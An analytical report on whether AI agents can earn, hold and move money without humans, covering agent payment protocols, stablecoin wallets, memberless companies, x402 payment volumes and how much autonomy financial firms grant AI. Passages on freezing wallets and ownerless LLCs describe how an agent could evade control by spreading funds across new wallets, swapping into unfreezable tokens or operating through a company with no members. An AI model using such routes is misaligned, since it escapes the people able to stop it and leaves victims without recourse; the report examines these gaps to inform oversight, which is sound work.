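It takes a long time to tell skill from luck. Suppose skill adds an average of 1% a month to an agent's returns, and those returns typically vary by 10 percentage points from month to month. The agent would have to trade for (2 × 10 / 1)² = 400 months, or about 33 years, before its average gain from skill reached twice the statistical error. A larger or steadier advantage could be identified sooner, but a contest lasting weeks can reveal only a very large one. Outsiders would also need to know that no person had approved the trades. *Paper Agents, Paper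 Gains* could not establish this for the cryptocurrency projects it examined.

### What would count as self-funding

Claims that an agent "made a profit" can rest on three quite different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of profit | Who bears the costs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | The experimenters pay the real bills while the agent earns imaginary money | Whether an agent can manage a long task under fixed rules |
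| With hidden human support | The operator supplies labour, equipment or computing without charging the business | Whether real customers will buy from an agent |
| Audited | The business pays for everything, and an independent accountant checks the records | Whether the business covers its costs |

Vending-Bench produces the first kind, and the later part of Project Vend produces the second. None of the businesses described here has yet reported an audited profit. Even an audited profit would not prove that an agent funds itself, because the owner may still pay for the agent and keep what is left. For example, if Andon Market became profitable but Andon Labs kept paying Anthropic's bill, Luna would still not be funding itself.

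A convincing test would give an agent a single fixed sum of money. The agent would pay the same prices as other customers for its model, tools and servers, and it would pay for failed attempts from the same account. It could employ people but would have to pay them from its earnings. If the operator rescued it from a bad contract, the accounts would include the operator's time at a normal wage. The customers would be strangers who wanted the product, since the developer's friends and people curious about an AI shopkeeper would soon stop coming.

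The test would also have to last long enough to include bad months, perhaps a year, and the agent should end with at least as much money as it started with. Otherwise it might only have been spending its initial funds slowly, as the agents in *AI Agent Economics* did. Profit from selling the original equipment or from a rise in a cryptocurrency's price wouldn't count as income from work.

Finally, whoever runs such a test should report every agent that started, including those that failed. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to agents with access to email, banking and a web browser, so many more experiments will follow. If 1,000 agents start and each has a 1% chance of ending the year ahead by luck alone, about ten will do so, and their owners will be the most likely to publish their results.

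## Can an AI agent hold and move money without a person behind it?

An AI agent that made a profit would need somewhere to keep the money and a way to pay its bills. It could not open a bank account in its own name, because banks and payment firms must verify who a customer is and who owns it, and software has no legal identity. But software can create a blockchain wallet in less than a second without an identity check.

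An AI agent can get access to money in three ways. It can spend from a person's card or bank account with that person's permission. It can pay from a wallet, usually in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that a company issues, backs with reserves, and tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Or it can run a company or trust that owns the assets.

| Route | Who passes identity checks | Who can freeze the money | Who can reverse a payment | Who is liable |
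|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card or bank account | The account holder | The account holder, the bank or the card network | The bank, through a refund or chargeback | The account holder or the bank, depending on what the holder authorised |
| Stablecoin wallet | Nobody, unless a regulated firm hosts the wallet | The company that issues the stablecoin | Normally only the recipient, by sending the money back | The wallet's owner, if anyone can find one |
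| Company or trust | The people who own, control or administer it | Its bank, a court or a stablecoin issuer | Depends on how it pays | The company or trustee, and sometimes the founder |

### Spending from a person's account

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a common format for proving what a user has allowed an agent to buy. The user digitally signs a record, called a mandate, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. For example, a runner might sign a mandate for one pair of shoes at no more than £120, valid until Friday. If the agent finds a pair at £110 and the retailer signs an offer at that price, the agent can accept it under the mandate while the runner is asleep. The card issuer learns that an agent is buying without its user present, and can approve or decline the payment. If the runner is at the screen, they approve the exact basket instead.

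Visa and Mastercard have adapted a technique from phone payments, in which a number called a token stands in for the real card number. Under their agent schemes, each token belongs to one agent acting for one cardholder. The issuer can limit what the token can be used to buy, or cancel it without replacing the card.

A signed limit is useful evidence in a dispute. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June discussion that the law firm sponsored and the Fintech Foundation and Vanderbilt Law School hosted. It gives the example of an agent with a £200 limit that finds the product for £202. A token with a hard cap would block the purchase. If the limit existed only in the agent's written instructions, the agent might buy the product anyway because the difference was only £2. Participants thought a precise mandate would answer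 most questions about liability, but they worried that people would start giving agents open-ended instructions in conversation, making it much less clear what they had agreed to.

Existing security rules are also hard to apply to agents. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains that "strong customer authentication" requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a fingerprint, and that the payer must know the amount and the payee. Someone who sets up an agent in advance cannot know what it will buy. The bank could authenticate the person once and let the agent reuse that approval, or the person could list trusted shops beforehand. Whether either arrangement satisfies the rules depends on the details of the consent.

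Bank payments can work in a similar way. In September 2026 the payments firm GoCardless and the food bank charity Trussell collected what GoCardless calls the UK's first live account-to-account payment through an agent. According to GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026), a donor discusses a donation with the agent, the agent sets up a Direct Debit, and the donor confirms it in a checkout inside the chat. The donor can cancel at any time and has the usual Direct Debit protection. GoCardless concludes that such payments suit agents particularly well, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells them. Because a person confirmed the payment, the test provides little evidence about agents that pay unsupervised.

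Binding a person to an AI agent's purchase is easier than deciding who should bear the loss when the agent makes a mistake. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. But according to Clifford Chance's summary, there is no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. The law of agency covers one person acting for another, and an AI agent is not a person. Some participants saw little new in this, because courts and regulators have already dealt with automated trading. They expected difficult cases mainly where AI systems combine with other unpredictable tools, which makes control and ownership less clear. Others thought that agents with broad discretion would raise new questions. Participants also expected lawsuits soon, including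 some over agents that run up large bills while legitimately pursuing what their users asked for.

For some frauds in Britain, the payment firms that sent and received the money already each pay half of the reimbursement, up to a cap of £85,000, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Extending a similar rule to agents could expose these firms to large losses because agents can authorise many payments quickly. If one flaw led 10,000 agents to send a fraudster £500 each, the firms would owe £5 million between them. Clifford Chance's participants worried that licensed firms would bear most of the burden because regulators cannot reach the companies that build the agents and protocols. Banks would then have good reason to refuse agents' payments.

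The British government has promised rules to fill the gap. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) describes a Treasury plan from July for a "trust framework" covering liability, agents' identity and how machines authenticate one another. The plan draws on the Mills Review, a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which found that current payment rules assume a human approves each transaction.

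### What the FCA expects of banks and technology companies

On 24 November 2026, ahead of the new framework, the FCA, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published guidance for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The trade publication The Paypers reports that, under the guidance, firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

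The FCA therefore lets banks decide whether to accept such payments. Their senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules, even when another company supplied the AI. Penalties for breaking those rules include fines, bans on individuals and prosecution, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*.

A firm that calls itself a technology company may still need the FCA's authorisation if its agent provides payment services, arranges credit or gives financial advice. The FCA's guidance coincided with the British launch of Muse, Meta's personal agent. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that Muse can renew car insurance and make purchases in Britain but, unlike the American version, cannot see users' bank balances or investments. Meta says it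 will connect Muse to UK banking services only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any necessary licences.

Banks also limit automated access to accounts. Under Britain's open banking rules, a company that reads customers' accounts or starts payments from them needs authorisation and the customer's consent. Banks must generally give authorised companies access, but they can block access that they have good reason to think is unauthorised or fraudulent. An agent that logs in with its user's password does not have this authorisation, and the bank's fraud systems may lock it out. Clifford Chance's participants suggested adapting the existing category for companies that start payments from customers' bank accounts, so that agents could work through a licensed firm.

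These limits work well against a company like Meta, which has a British business to protect, but less well against an anonymous developer whose agent imitates a person at a keyboard. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that in mid-November financial officials on opposite sides of the world were still asking how institutions could determine whether a customer's agent had authority to move money. Two weeks earlier, the FCA and three other British regulators had published a joint statement on personal agents, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It explains how existing law applies to these agents but does not create a new system for identifying them.

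### Paying from a wallet

x402, which Coinbase developed with Cloudflare, lets software pay in a few seconds without a bank. An agent requests, for example, a weather forecast from a website. The website returns the code "402 Payment Required", a price of perhaps one cent and the address to pay. The agent signs an authorisation for exactly that amount and sends its request again. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The website then delivers the forecast.

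Nobody in this sequence has to ask who the agent is. A regulated firm that hosts the wallet will have identified its customer, but if the agent's software holds the keys itself, nobody has to have identified anyone. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, notes that public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but most owners don't, and nobody verifies the claims of those who do. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) adds that the blockchain record doesn't show whether a transfer came from x402, because the request and the price quotation happen off the blockchain.

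Agents' payments are harder to supervise because, as Hodge points out, each is too small to reach almost any value threshold, while their number exceeds almost any volume threshold. A bank that reviewed customers once they had spent $1,000 would not review an agent paying four cents at a time until its 25,000th payment. If the bank instead reviewed everyone who made 100 payments a day, it would flag nearly every agent.

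If the website takes the money and delivers nothing, the agent can ask for a refund, but the transfer is final and there is no card issuer to complain to. Payment law gives British users little extra protection. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* explains that Parliament's new legislation on cryptoassets did not yet provide for the use of stablecoins in regulated payment services.

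The reverse problem is more serious for control. Someone cheated by an agent must find its owner before they can sue. One of Clifford Chance's participants thought an agent's identity would ultimately depend on who owns the hardware. That works if the agent runs on its developer's own computer. If it runs on a rented server, the victim would trace it to a hosting company, which may know only the customer's email address and wallet.

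### Can anybody freeze the wallet?

The company that issues a stablecoin can stop it from moving, even if an AI agent holds the private key to the wallet. Some advocates of autonomous agents say nobody can disable a wallet, which is true in the sense that the blockchain has no manager who can take away the key. An agent that holds its own key can keep signing payments for as long as it runs, but a signature is useful only if it moves something that other people accept.

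Hodge found that 99.6% of the value of x402 payments was in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. Circle can stop an address from sending or receiving USDC by adding it to a blocklist in the software that runs the token. It did this in August 2022 after the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' digital money to hide where it came from. Tether, which issues a larger stablecoin, can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to a victim, so some stablecoin payments are in effect reversible. The GENIUS Act, a US law of 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to have the technical means to carry out lawful orders to freeze or seize tokens.

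An agent with all its savings in USDC can therefore lose access to them in a single transaction. But the issuer must first identify the address, and usually needs a legal reason to freeze it. That may take days, while an agent can open new wallets in seconds and spread its money among them. An agent that spends its income every day would lose very little in a freeze. It would have to give its customers a new address, which is inconvenient but free.

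The agent could also exchange its USDC for ether or bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them. Thieves often do this with stolen stablecoins. But the value of the agent's reserves would then rise and fall with the market. If it needed $175 a week and kept four weeks' reserves in ether, a 20% fall in the price would cost it $140, or most of a week's expenses. It would also have fewer places to spend the money, since nearly every seller in the x402 catalogue wants USDC.

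Identity checks apply again when someone exchanges tokens for bank money. In the European Union, regulated crypto firms must meet the same identity and anti-money-laundering requirements as banks, according to Clifford Chance's summary. To pay a landlord by bank transfer, an agent would need an account at such a firm, or a person willing to lend it one. An agent that sold its services for USDC and bought its computing with USDC would never need bank money. Its suppliers would face the checks instead if they wanted ordinary money for rent and wages, and their exchange could ask where the tokens came from.

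Such a closed circuit would include few sellers today. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the main catalogue of services that accept x402. They found 25,163 offers but only 811 distinct payment recipients on Base, the Coinbase blockchain that carries most of the traffic. When they contacted the 910 websites behind these offers, about half returned a working request for payment.

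Facilitators are another possible point of control. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator handles 64% of the x402 payments on Base. If it refused to serve an agent, that would be a serious obstacle, but the agent could use another facilitator or pay the network fee itself.

So people can block an agent's money more easily than the claim about wallets suggests, if they know which addresses it uses. Their power is still weaker than a bank's, because a bank can look up every account in a customer's name, while Circle would have to discover an unknown agent's addresses one at a time.

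### A company with nobody in it

Most agent-run companies have people behind them. Andon Labs, for example, signed the lease for the shop that its agent Luna manages. An unpaid supplier knows whom to sue, and the company's owners can replace Luna whenever they like.

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a company's owners could leave and let software control it. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a kind of US company whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules. A person sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides, puts money into the company, and then resigns. If the law allows the company to continue, it now has assets and a set of instructions but no members.

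The software would act through the LLC, which is already a legal person and can own property, sign contracts and sue. The software would not become a legal person itself. Bayern's idea is more practical than a campaign for machine rights, because it needs no new legislation and nobody has to believe that software deserves rights.

The idea depends on a contested reading of company law. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC law, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern read this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, objected in 2018 that courts would reject this reading because legislators plainly assumed that a company would have members. Supporters have a fallback in which two LLCs become each other's only member, so that each has an owner but no human stands behind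 either. No court is known to have ruled on an AI-run company of either kind.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took the possibility Bayern raised seriously and thought it dangerous. LoPucki argued in 2018 that a state that closed the gap might only send these companies elsewhere, because jurisdictions earn fees by registering companies and compete for the business. A company registered in a permissive place can usually do business in stricter ones.

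Several US states have passed laws against AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws prevent an agent from owning money in its own name, but they less clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, in which the LLC owns the money and software makes the LLC's decisions. Requiring human involvement in every company would address the problem more directly. British law comes close to this. Every company must have at least one human director, and a subsidiary generally cannot hold shares in its parent, which prevents two companies from owning each other.

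Even a valid company without members would struggle to use a bank, because American banks normally have to identify an individual who controls a company before opening an account for it. A founder could open the account and then resign, but the bank would still have the founder's name on file and might notice at its next review that nobody had taken over. The company could instead keep its money in stablecoins, which could be frozen just as they could in any other wallet, but it could still sign a contract with a hosting company.

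Anyone the company harmed could claim its assets, but limited liability normally protects the owners' other property. A company with $500 could cause a $50,000 loss and leave its victims with almost nothing. If the victims could find the founder, they might persuade a court to hold the founder responsible for setting up a dangerous business and abandoning it.

A trust gives the agent less independence. The assets must legally belong to a trustee, which can only be a person or a company. The agent might choose every investment, but the trustee would pass the identity checks, answer to the beneficiaries and be able to dismiss the agent.

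### How much agents actually pay

Wallet payments are much easier to count than purchases with a person's card, because blockchains are public, while only banks and card networks can see who used a card. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* counts about $15.0 million in x402 payments, after adjustments, across 109.6 million transactions since May 2025. A newer rival, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo, carried about $25,000 in its first few weeks. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives a count from the analysis firm Chainalysis that covers only Base and runs to the end of September 2026. Hodge's total is higher, at 198.9 million transactions on three blockchains, worth $52.7 million, or about 26 cents per transaction.

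None of these totals measures trade between agents and independent sellers. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. They checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it. They identified these groups by signs such as a single source funding hundreds of wallets with identical sums.

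| What the payment record shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money reached someone outside any known group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In one linked group, an operator gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, and 98% of the money that arrived there went back to the operator. Three other wallets made 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other in November 2025. This was cheap because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled only about $356,000.

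An internal payment isn't necessarily fake, because a company that manages wallets for many customers might produce the same pattern when it moves money between them. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for genuine independent trade. The upper limit is $20.3 million, the amount they couldn't show to be fictitious. The lower limit is $187,861, the amount they could show had reached a service they could name in the catalogue. The upper limit is more than 100 times the lower one, and the blockchain record can't narrow the range.

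Hodge instead asked how many of the payers were agents. A simple script that buys the same data every hour leaves the same record as an AI agent. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A loose test counted payers whose payments varied in size and averaged less than a dollar. A strict test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Over about 16 months, payers who passed the loose test accounted for 7.5% of the remaining value, or roughly $1.9 million, and those who passed the strict test accounted for 0.6%, or roughly $154,000. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that do one job and always pay the same price.

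Reports of rapid growth call for similar caution. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins*, an Argentine report, attributes 66.3 million payments in 90 days to AI agents. It says the busiest week of the year had 8.7 million transfers, together worth about $368,000. Yet the speakers at Clifford Chance's event in June said x402 volumes had fallen considerably, and wondered whether rewards for users had inflated the earlier figures. Ling and colleagues found that the largest rises and falls came mostly from individual operators starting and stopping campaigns. They also found fewer payers making more payments each, which is not what one would expect if agents were spreading through the economy.

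Even the highest of these figures is tiny beside ordinary payments. Visa processes about $14.5 trillion a year, according to Alain AI Lab's *The 15 Trillion Dollar AI Agent Economy Cannot Function Without Crypto* (2026), a promotional report that is good enough only for an order of magnitude. At that rate, about $460,000 a second, Visa would process Hodge's entire $52.7 million in less than two minutes. The x402 payments that agents probably made come to about $1.4 million a year by Hodge's loose test, which Visa would process in about three seconds. The smaller total by the strict test would take about a quarter of a second.

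These ratios leave out what agents buy with their users' cards, which could be a larger sum. According to Clifford Chance's summary, OpenAI has withdrawn a pilot that let people check out inside its chatbot, which is one sign that this market is still immature. Even rapid growth in card purchases would not mean that agents were moving money without people, because each card has an identified account holder.

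A small total doesn't rule out a single ownerless agent either, because one agent might need only a few hundred dollars a week. Proving that such an agent existed would require showing that it covered its costs and that no person held a copy of its key. The second condition is hard to verify because copying a key leaves no trace on the blockchain. A freeze would test whether the issuer of the agent's tokens could stop it. If the issuer blocked the agent's address and the agent resumed business the next day with a new wallet and the same customers, the freeze would have been little more than a nuisance.

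## How much authority have financial firms given to AI?

AI agents move only tiny sums through their own wallets, but banks and investment firms have let simpler software place far larger orders for decades. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* quotes 2022 estimates that algorithms accounted for about 60–73% of trading in US shares, 40–50% in European shares and more than 70% in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. In India, algorithms accounted for over half of share trading on the National Stock Exchange by mid-2025, and their share of the market had grown fourfold in a decade, according to Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump*.

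Such figures vary a good deal with the definition. High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made up between 24% and 43% of the value traded in a sample of 100 shares in May 2013, depending on the method of counting. These figures come from a study by the EU's securities regulator, summarised in CMS's *ESMA* (2014).

A high share of algorithmic trading also doesn't mean that software decides what to buy. Suppose a fund manager decides to buy a million shares, and a program splits the purchase into 2,000 orders of 500 to avoid pushing up the price. All 2,000 orders count as algorithmic, although a person chose the company and the amount. Other programs do choose what to trade, but they follow fixed rules.

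An agent plans its own steps, which a trading algorithm need not do, so the large share of trading done by algorithms is poor evidence of how much firms trust agents. Surveys specifically about agents are better evidence.

### Two firms out of 105

The most detailed of these is the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, only 105 completed the full version, which included the questions about agents. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) gives the results for four levels of autonomy. The numbers of firms in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

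| Level | What the agent does | Share of firms | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Recommends, while people decide | 80% | 84 |
| Restricted action | Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Acts, but needs human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Starts and carries out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

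A firm with several agents can appear in more than one row. Most firms use agents for office work and coding. Only 16% let them handle communications with customers automatically, though that would rise to 34% if firms carried out their plans. For executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, the figure is no more than 9% (about nine firms), even including plans for the next year.

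The 2% has attracted the most attention, but the 46% may matter more for control. A firm could describe an agent as restricted even if it paid any invoice under £1,000 from a listed supplier without anyone approving each payment. That is still ordinary delegation, but it means low figures for broad autonomy don't show that a person approves everything else.

A count of firms also doesn't show how much each agent can do. A bank that lets an agent sort its internal email without supervision might belong in the top category, while a bank whose agent sends £1 billion a day under fixed rules would not. The count also gives every firm equal weight, although a few firms have much of the AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten respondents with the most AI had 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those with high materiality,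 meaning the systems that matter most to a firm's finances, decisions or customers. If one of those ten gave an agent more authority, AI's overall authority in the sector could change substantially, but the survey result would change by only one percentage point.

The sample is also small. If the 105 firms had been chosen at random, finding two that give AI broad autonomy would be consistent with a true share of about 0.2% to 7%. They weren't chosen at random, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector. The 80% figure is uncertain for the same reason. If none of the 91 firms that skipped the full survey had an agent, the share among all respondents would be 43%.

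In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), fully autonomous decisions also accounted for 2%, but that was a share of AI uses, not of firms. Those uses included many older statistical models. A model that automatically blocks a suspicious card payment, for example, makes a decision without a person but doesn't plan anything. The two figures therefore don't show that the level of autonomy has stayed the same.

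### Why another survey found 93%

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's press release *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026) reported that 62% of financial organisations had deployed agents and that 93% of those had given them "some form of autonomy". The trade publication CIO Dive repeated both figures without a breakdown. They suggest far more autonomy than the British figure of 2%.

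The Cloud Security Alliance's full report, *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), resolves most of the conflict. Of the organisations with agents, 55% gave them limited autonomy under active human oversight, which most people would call supervision. Another 33% let agents act alone in low-risk situations, and 5% let them act independently on critical matters. Together, these groups make up the 93%.

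The percentages also apply only to organisations that have agents. As a share of all respondents, those with conditional or high autonomy come to

62% × (33% + 5%) ≈ 24%

and those with high autonomy to 62% × 5%, or about 3%. In the British survey, between 22% and 24% of firms had agents with conditional or broad autonomy, depending on how many had both, and 2% had broad autonomy. So the two surveys give almost the same answer once the categories match.

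The close agreement is partly luck. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure computing, surveyed 340 professionals, several of whom could have worked for the same bank. It recruited them through its own members, partners and events. It also counted simple bots as agents, and its sponsor, Anjuna, sells software for controlling agents. Still, the figure for high autonomy was a few per cent in two quite different samples.

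A third survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agents. This included 29% of all firms that were running pilots and 23% that had gone further.

| | Bank of England | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Published October 2026 | Answers from October 2025 to January 2026 | Answers from January to March 2026 |
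| Who answered about agents | 105 firms in the UK | About 340 firms worldwide, mostly fintechs | Up to 340 professionals worldwide |
| What counted | Agents in use, including those that only advise | Systems that carry out many steps autonomously, including pilots | Agents in use, including simple bots |
| Share with agents | 80% | 52% | 62% |

The gap between 80% and 52% has several likely causes. The Cambridge answers are up to a year older, and AI changed quickly during that period. Cambridge also defined agents as systems that pursue a goal through a series of autonomous steps, so a firm whose only agent drafts recommendations might count in the British survey but not in Cambridge's. Finally, 37% of the Cambridge firms had fewer than 50 employees, and adoption was 47% among these firms, compared with 57% among larger ones.

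Fintechs in the Cambridge sample reported 57% adoption, against 45% for traditional institutions. The large number of fintechs therefore doesn't explain the gap with the British result, which would have been even wider in a sample of traditional institutions alone.

These definitions are so loose that a forecast can be right by one and wrong by another. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026. Among the British participants, the share had already reached twice that by October. By Cambridge's stricter measure, which counts only firms that had moved beyond pilots, the industry was at little more than half the predicted share when the year began.

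### What the large trading firms allow

Trading is where an AI agent could move the most money in the least time. According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported on 13 November 2026 that some of the largest firms do not let AI decide trades on its own: the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater. The policy presumably applies only to choosing trades, since large firms have long used algorithms to carry them out.

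These firms do let agents handle some of the work that leads up to a trade. Some of Citadel's investment teams have built AI versions of themselves that do their own research, as Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports from a conference in October. Citadel's interim chief technology officer said that strict controls keep the agents inside designated environments, but a partner at Bridgewater called the security of autonomous agents an unsolved problem.

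Even when a firm requires a person to make the final decision, AI can have a lot of influence over it. Suppose an agent reads reports on 5,000 companies and recommends five, and a manager buys shares in one of them. The manager made the decision but never considered the other 4,995. If the agent consistently overlooked a certain kind of company, the manager couldn't tell from the list of five. Citadel encourages the teams that study individual companies to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, rather than to form the investment case. That protects human judgement better than a shortlist does, because the person has a view before the AI offers one.

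AI can also affect trades through the software that places them. The Cloud Security Alliance says that Goldman Sachs introduced autonomous AI software engineers among its 12,000 developers in July 2025. In the Cambridge survey, software engineering was the most mature use of AI, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment. The Cambridge researchers warn that AI now produces too much code too fast for people to review it effectively by hand. Even if a firm bans AI from choosing trades, an agent could still change the program that prices an order or checks its size. To prevent this, the firm needs a separate rule on who may change trading code, and enough people to enforce it.

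Traders do not expect AI agents to trade on their own for some time. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that they cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They know the work well but have an obvious interest in not being replaced. Elsewhere in finance, firms are giving AI more authority. CIO Dive reports that the American bank BNY is deploying hundreds of "digital employees", and the FCA's *The Mills Review* says that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

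### Systems that belong to someone else

A bank can tightly limit what an agent is allowed to do and still depend on another company for how the agent behaves. If that company updates the model, the agent may start making different choices even if its permissions stay the same. The British surveys show that this dependence has grown.

| Share in the British surveys | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
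| AI systems that come from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| The same, among the most material systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest suppliers of cloud computing | – | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest suppliers of models | 18% | 44% | 54% |

The respondents and some of the questions changed between surveys, so small differences mean little. But the rise from 35% to 53% is large, and it concerns the systems that firms consider most important.

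Firms understand AI systems from suppliers much less well than their own. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems from suppliers. For the most material third-party systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts, according to Legal 500. A contract can entitle a bank to compensation after a failure, but it doesn't help the bank's staff notice that a model has begun to underestimate a risk.

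Firms can also protect themselves by changing supplier, but the evidence on how readily they can do this is mixed. Lewis Silkin says that firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 48% of respondents had changed their cloud strategy within a year, and 44% of those had moved work from one provider to another. Replacing a model is probably harder than moving data and programs, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions and the firm must test everything again.

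In the Cambridge survey, 76% of firms used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. These figures total 168%, so many firms use more than one supplier and could perhaps fall back on another. But one faulty update could still reach a large share of firms. Cloud computing has already had failures of this kind. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a fault at Google Cloud in June 2025 disrupted Lloyds Bank, Bank of Scotland and the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood at the same time.

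By November 2025 the European Union had designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to its financial sector and placed them under direct oversight, while the British Treasury had designated none by April 2026. Regulators, financial firms and AI suppliers also disagree about who should answer for harm. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed the main responsibility on the financial firm, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI suppliers.

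### Approving what nobody in the firm understands

Together, these findings suggest that a cautious firm in late 2026 might buy an agent from a supplier, have a person approve everything the agent proposes, and have no one on staff who knows how the agent reaches its proposals. Such a firm can stop any single action, but it is less clear whether it has effective control.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which ten are wrong. A reviewer who knows the suppliers and the contracts might catch eight of the ten. A reviewer who can't tell good proposals from bad ones, and rejects 5% of them to seem careful, will stop an average of 0.5 wrong payments and 49.5 correct ones. Only the first reviewer improves the outcome, although both have the same power to refuse and the firm's records would show in either case that a person had approved every payment made.

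A clerk can check an AI agent's payments by comparing each invoice with the order and the delivery note, without knowing how the model works. A firm can therefore keep real control over the payments of an agent it doesn't understand, as long as the clerk has the documents and the time to read them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control can come from outside the model.

Lending and investment decisions are harder to check. Nobody can look up whether a borrower will repay in six years, and an investment's profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether it was a sensible choice. The reviewer has to form an independent judgement, which takes nearly as much work as doing the job without the agent. A reviewer who skips that work can still veto the agent's decisions, but has no good basis for doing so.

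Boards have always depended on people whose reasoning they couldn't fully follow. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a November 2026 speech, according to Legal 500's summary, that delegation has long carried the risk that those who receive authority will use it for other ends. Firms manage human traders with limits, separate risk departments and bonuses. Limits and risk departments work for AI agents too. But a manager can question a trader and learn their habits over years, while a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight. A fault in a popular model can also affect many firms, whereas a trader's bad habits mainly affect one employer.

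Reviewers may also lose their skills. Chris Churchman, a partner at Goldman Sachs, warned on the bank's podcast that people who hand their thinking to AI could lose the ability to reason from first principles, according to Lider's *Wall Street na udaru AI-ja*. Junior bankers used to learn by doing routine analysis under experienced colleagues. If AI does that analysis, firms may lack senior staff in ten or twenty years who can tell when it is wrong. Greg Bond, chief investment officer of the fund manager Man Group, has a similar worry about current staff, which he calls "cognitive surrender". In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions were concerned about losing human oversight and institutional memory, compared with 42% of regulators.

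Human approval could become a weaker check even if a firm's rules stay the same. Most of today's reviewers learned the work before AI agents could do it. Their successors might have the same role but lack that experience.

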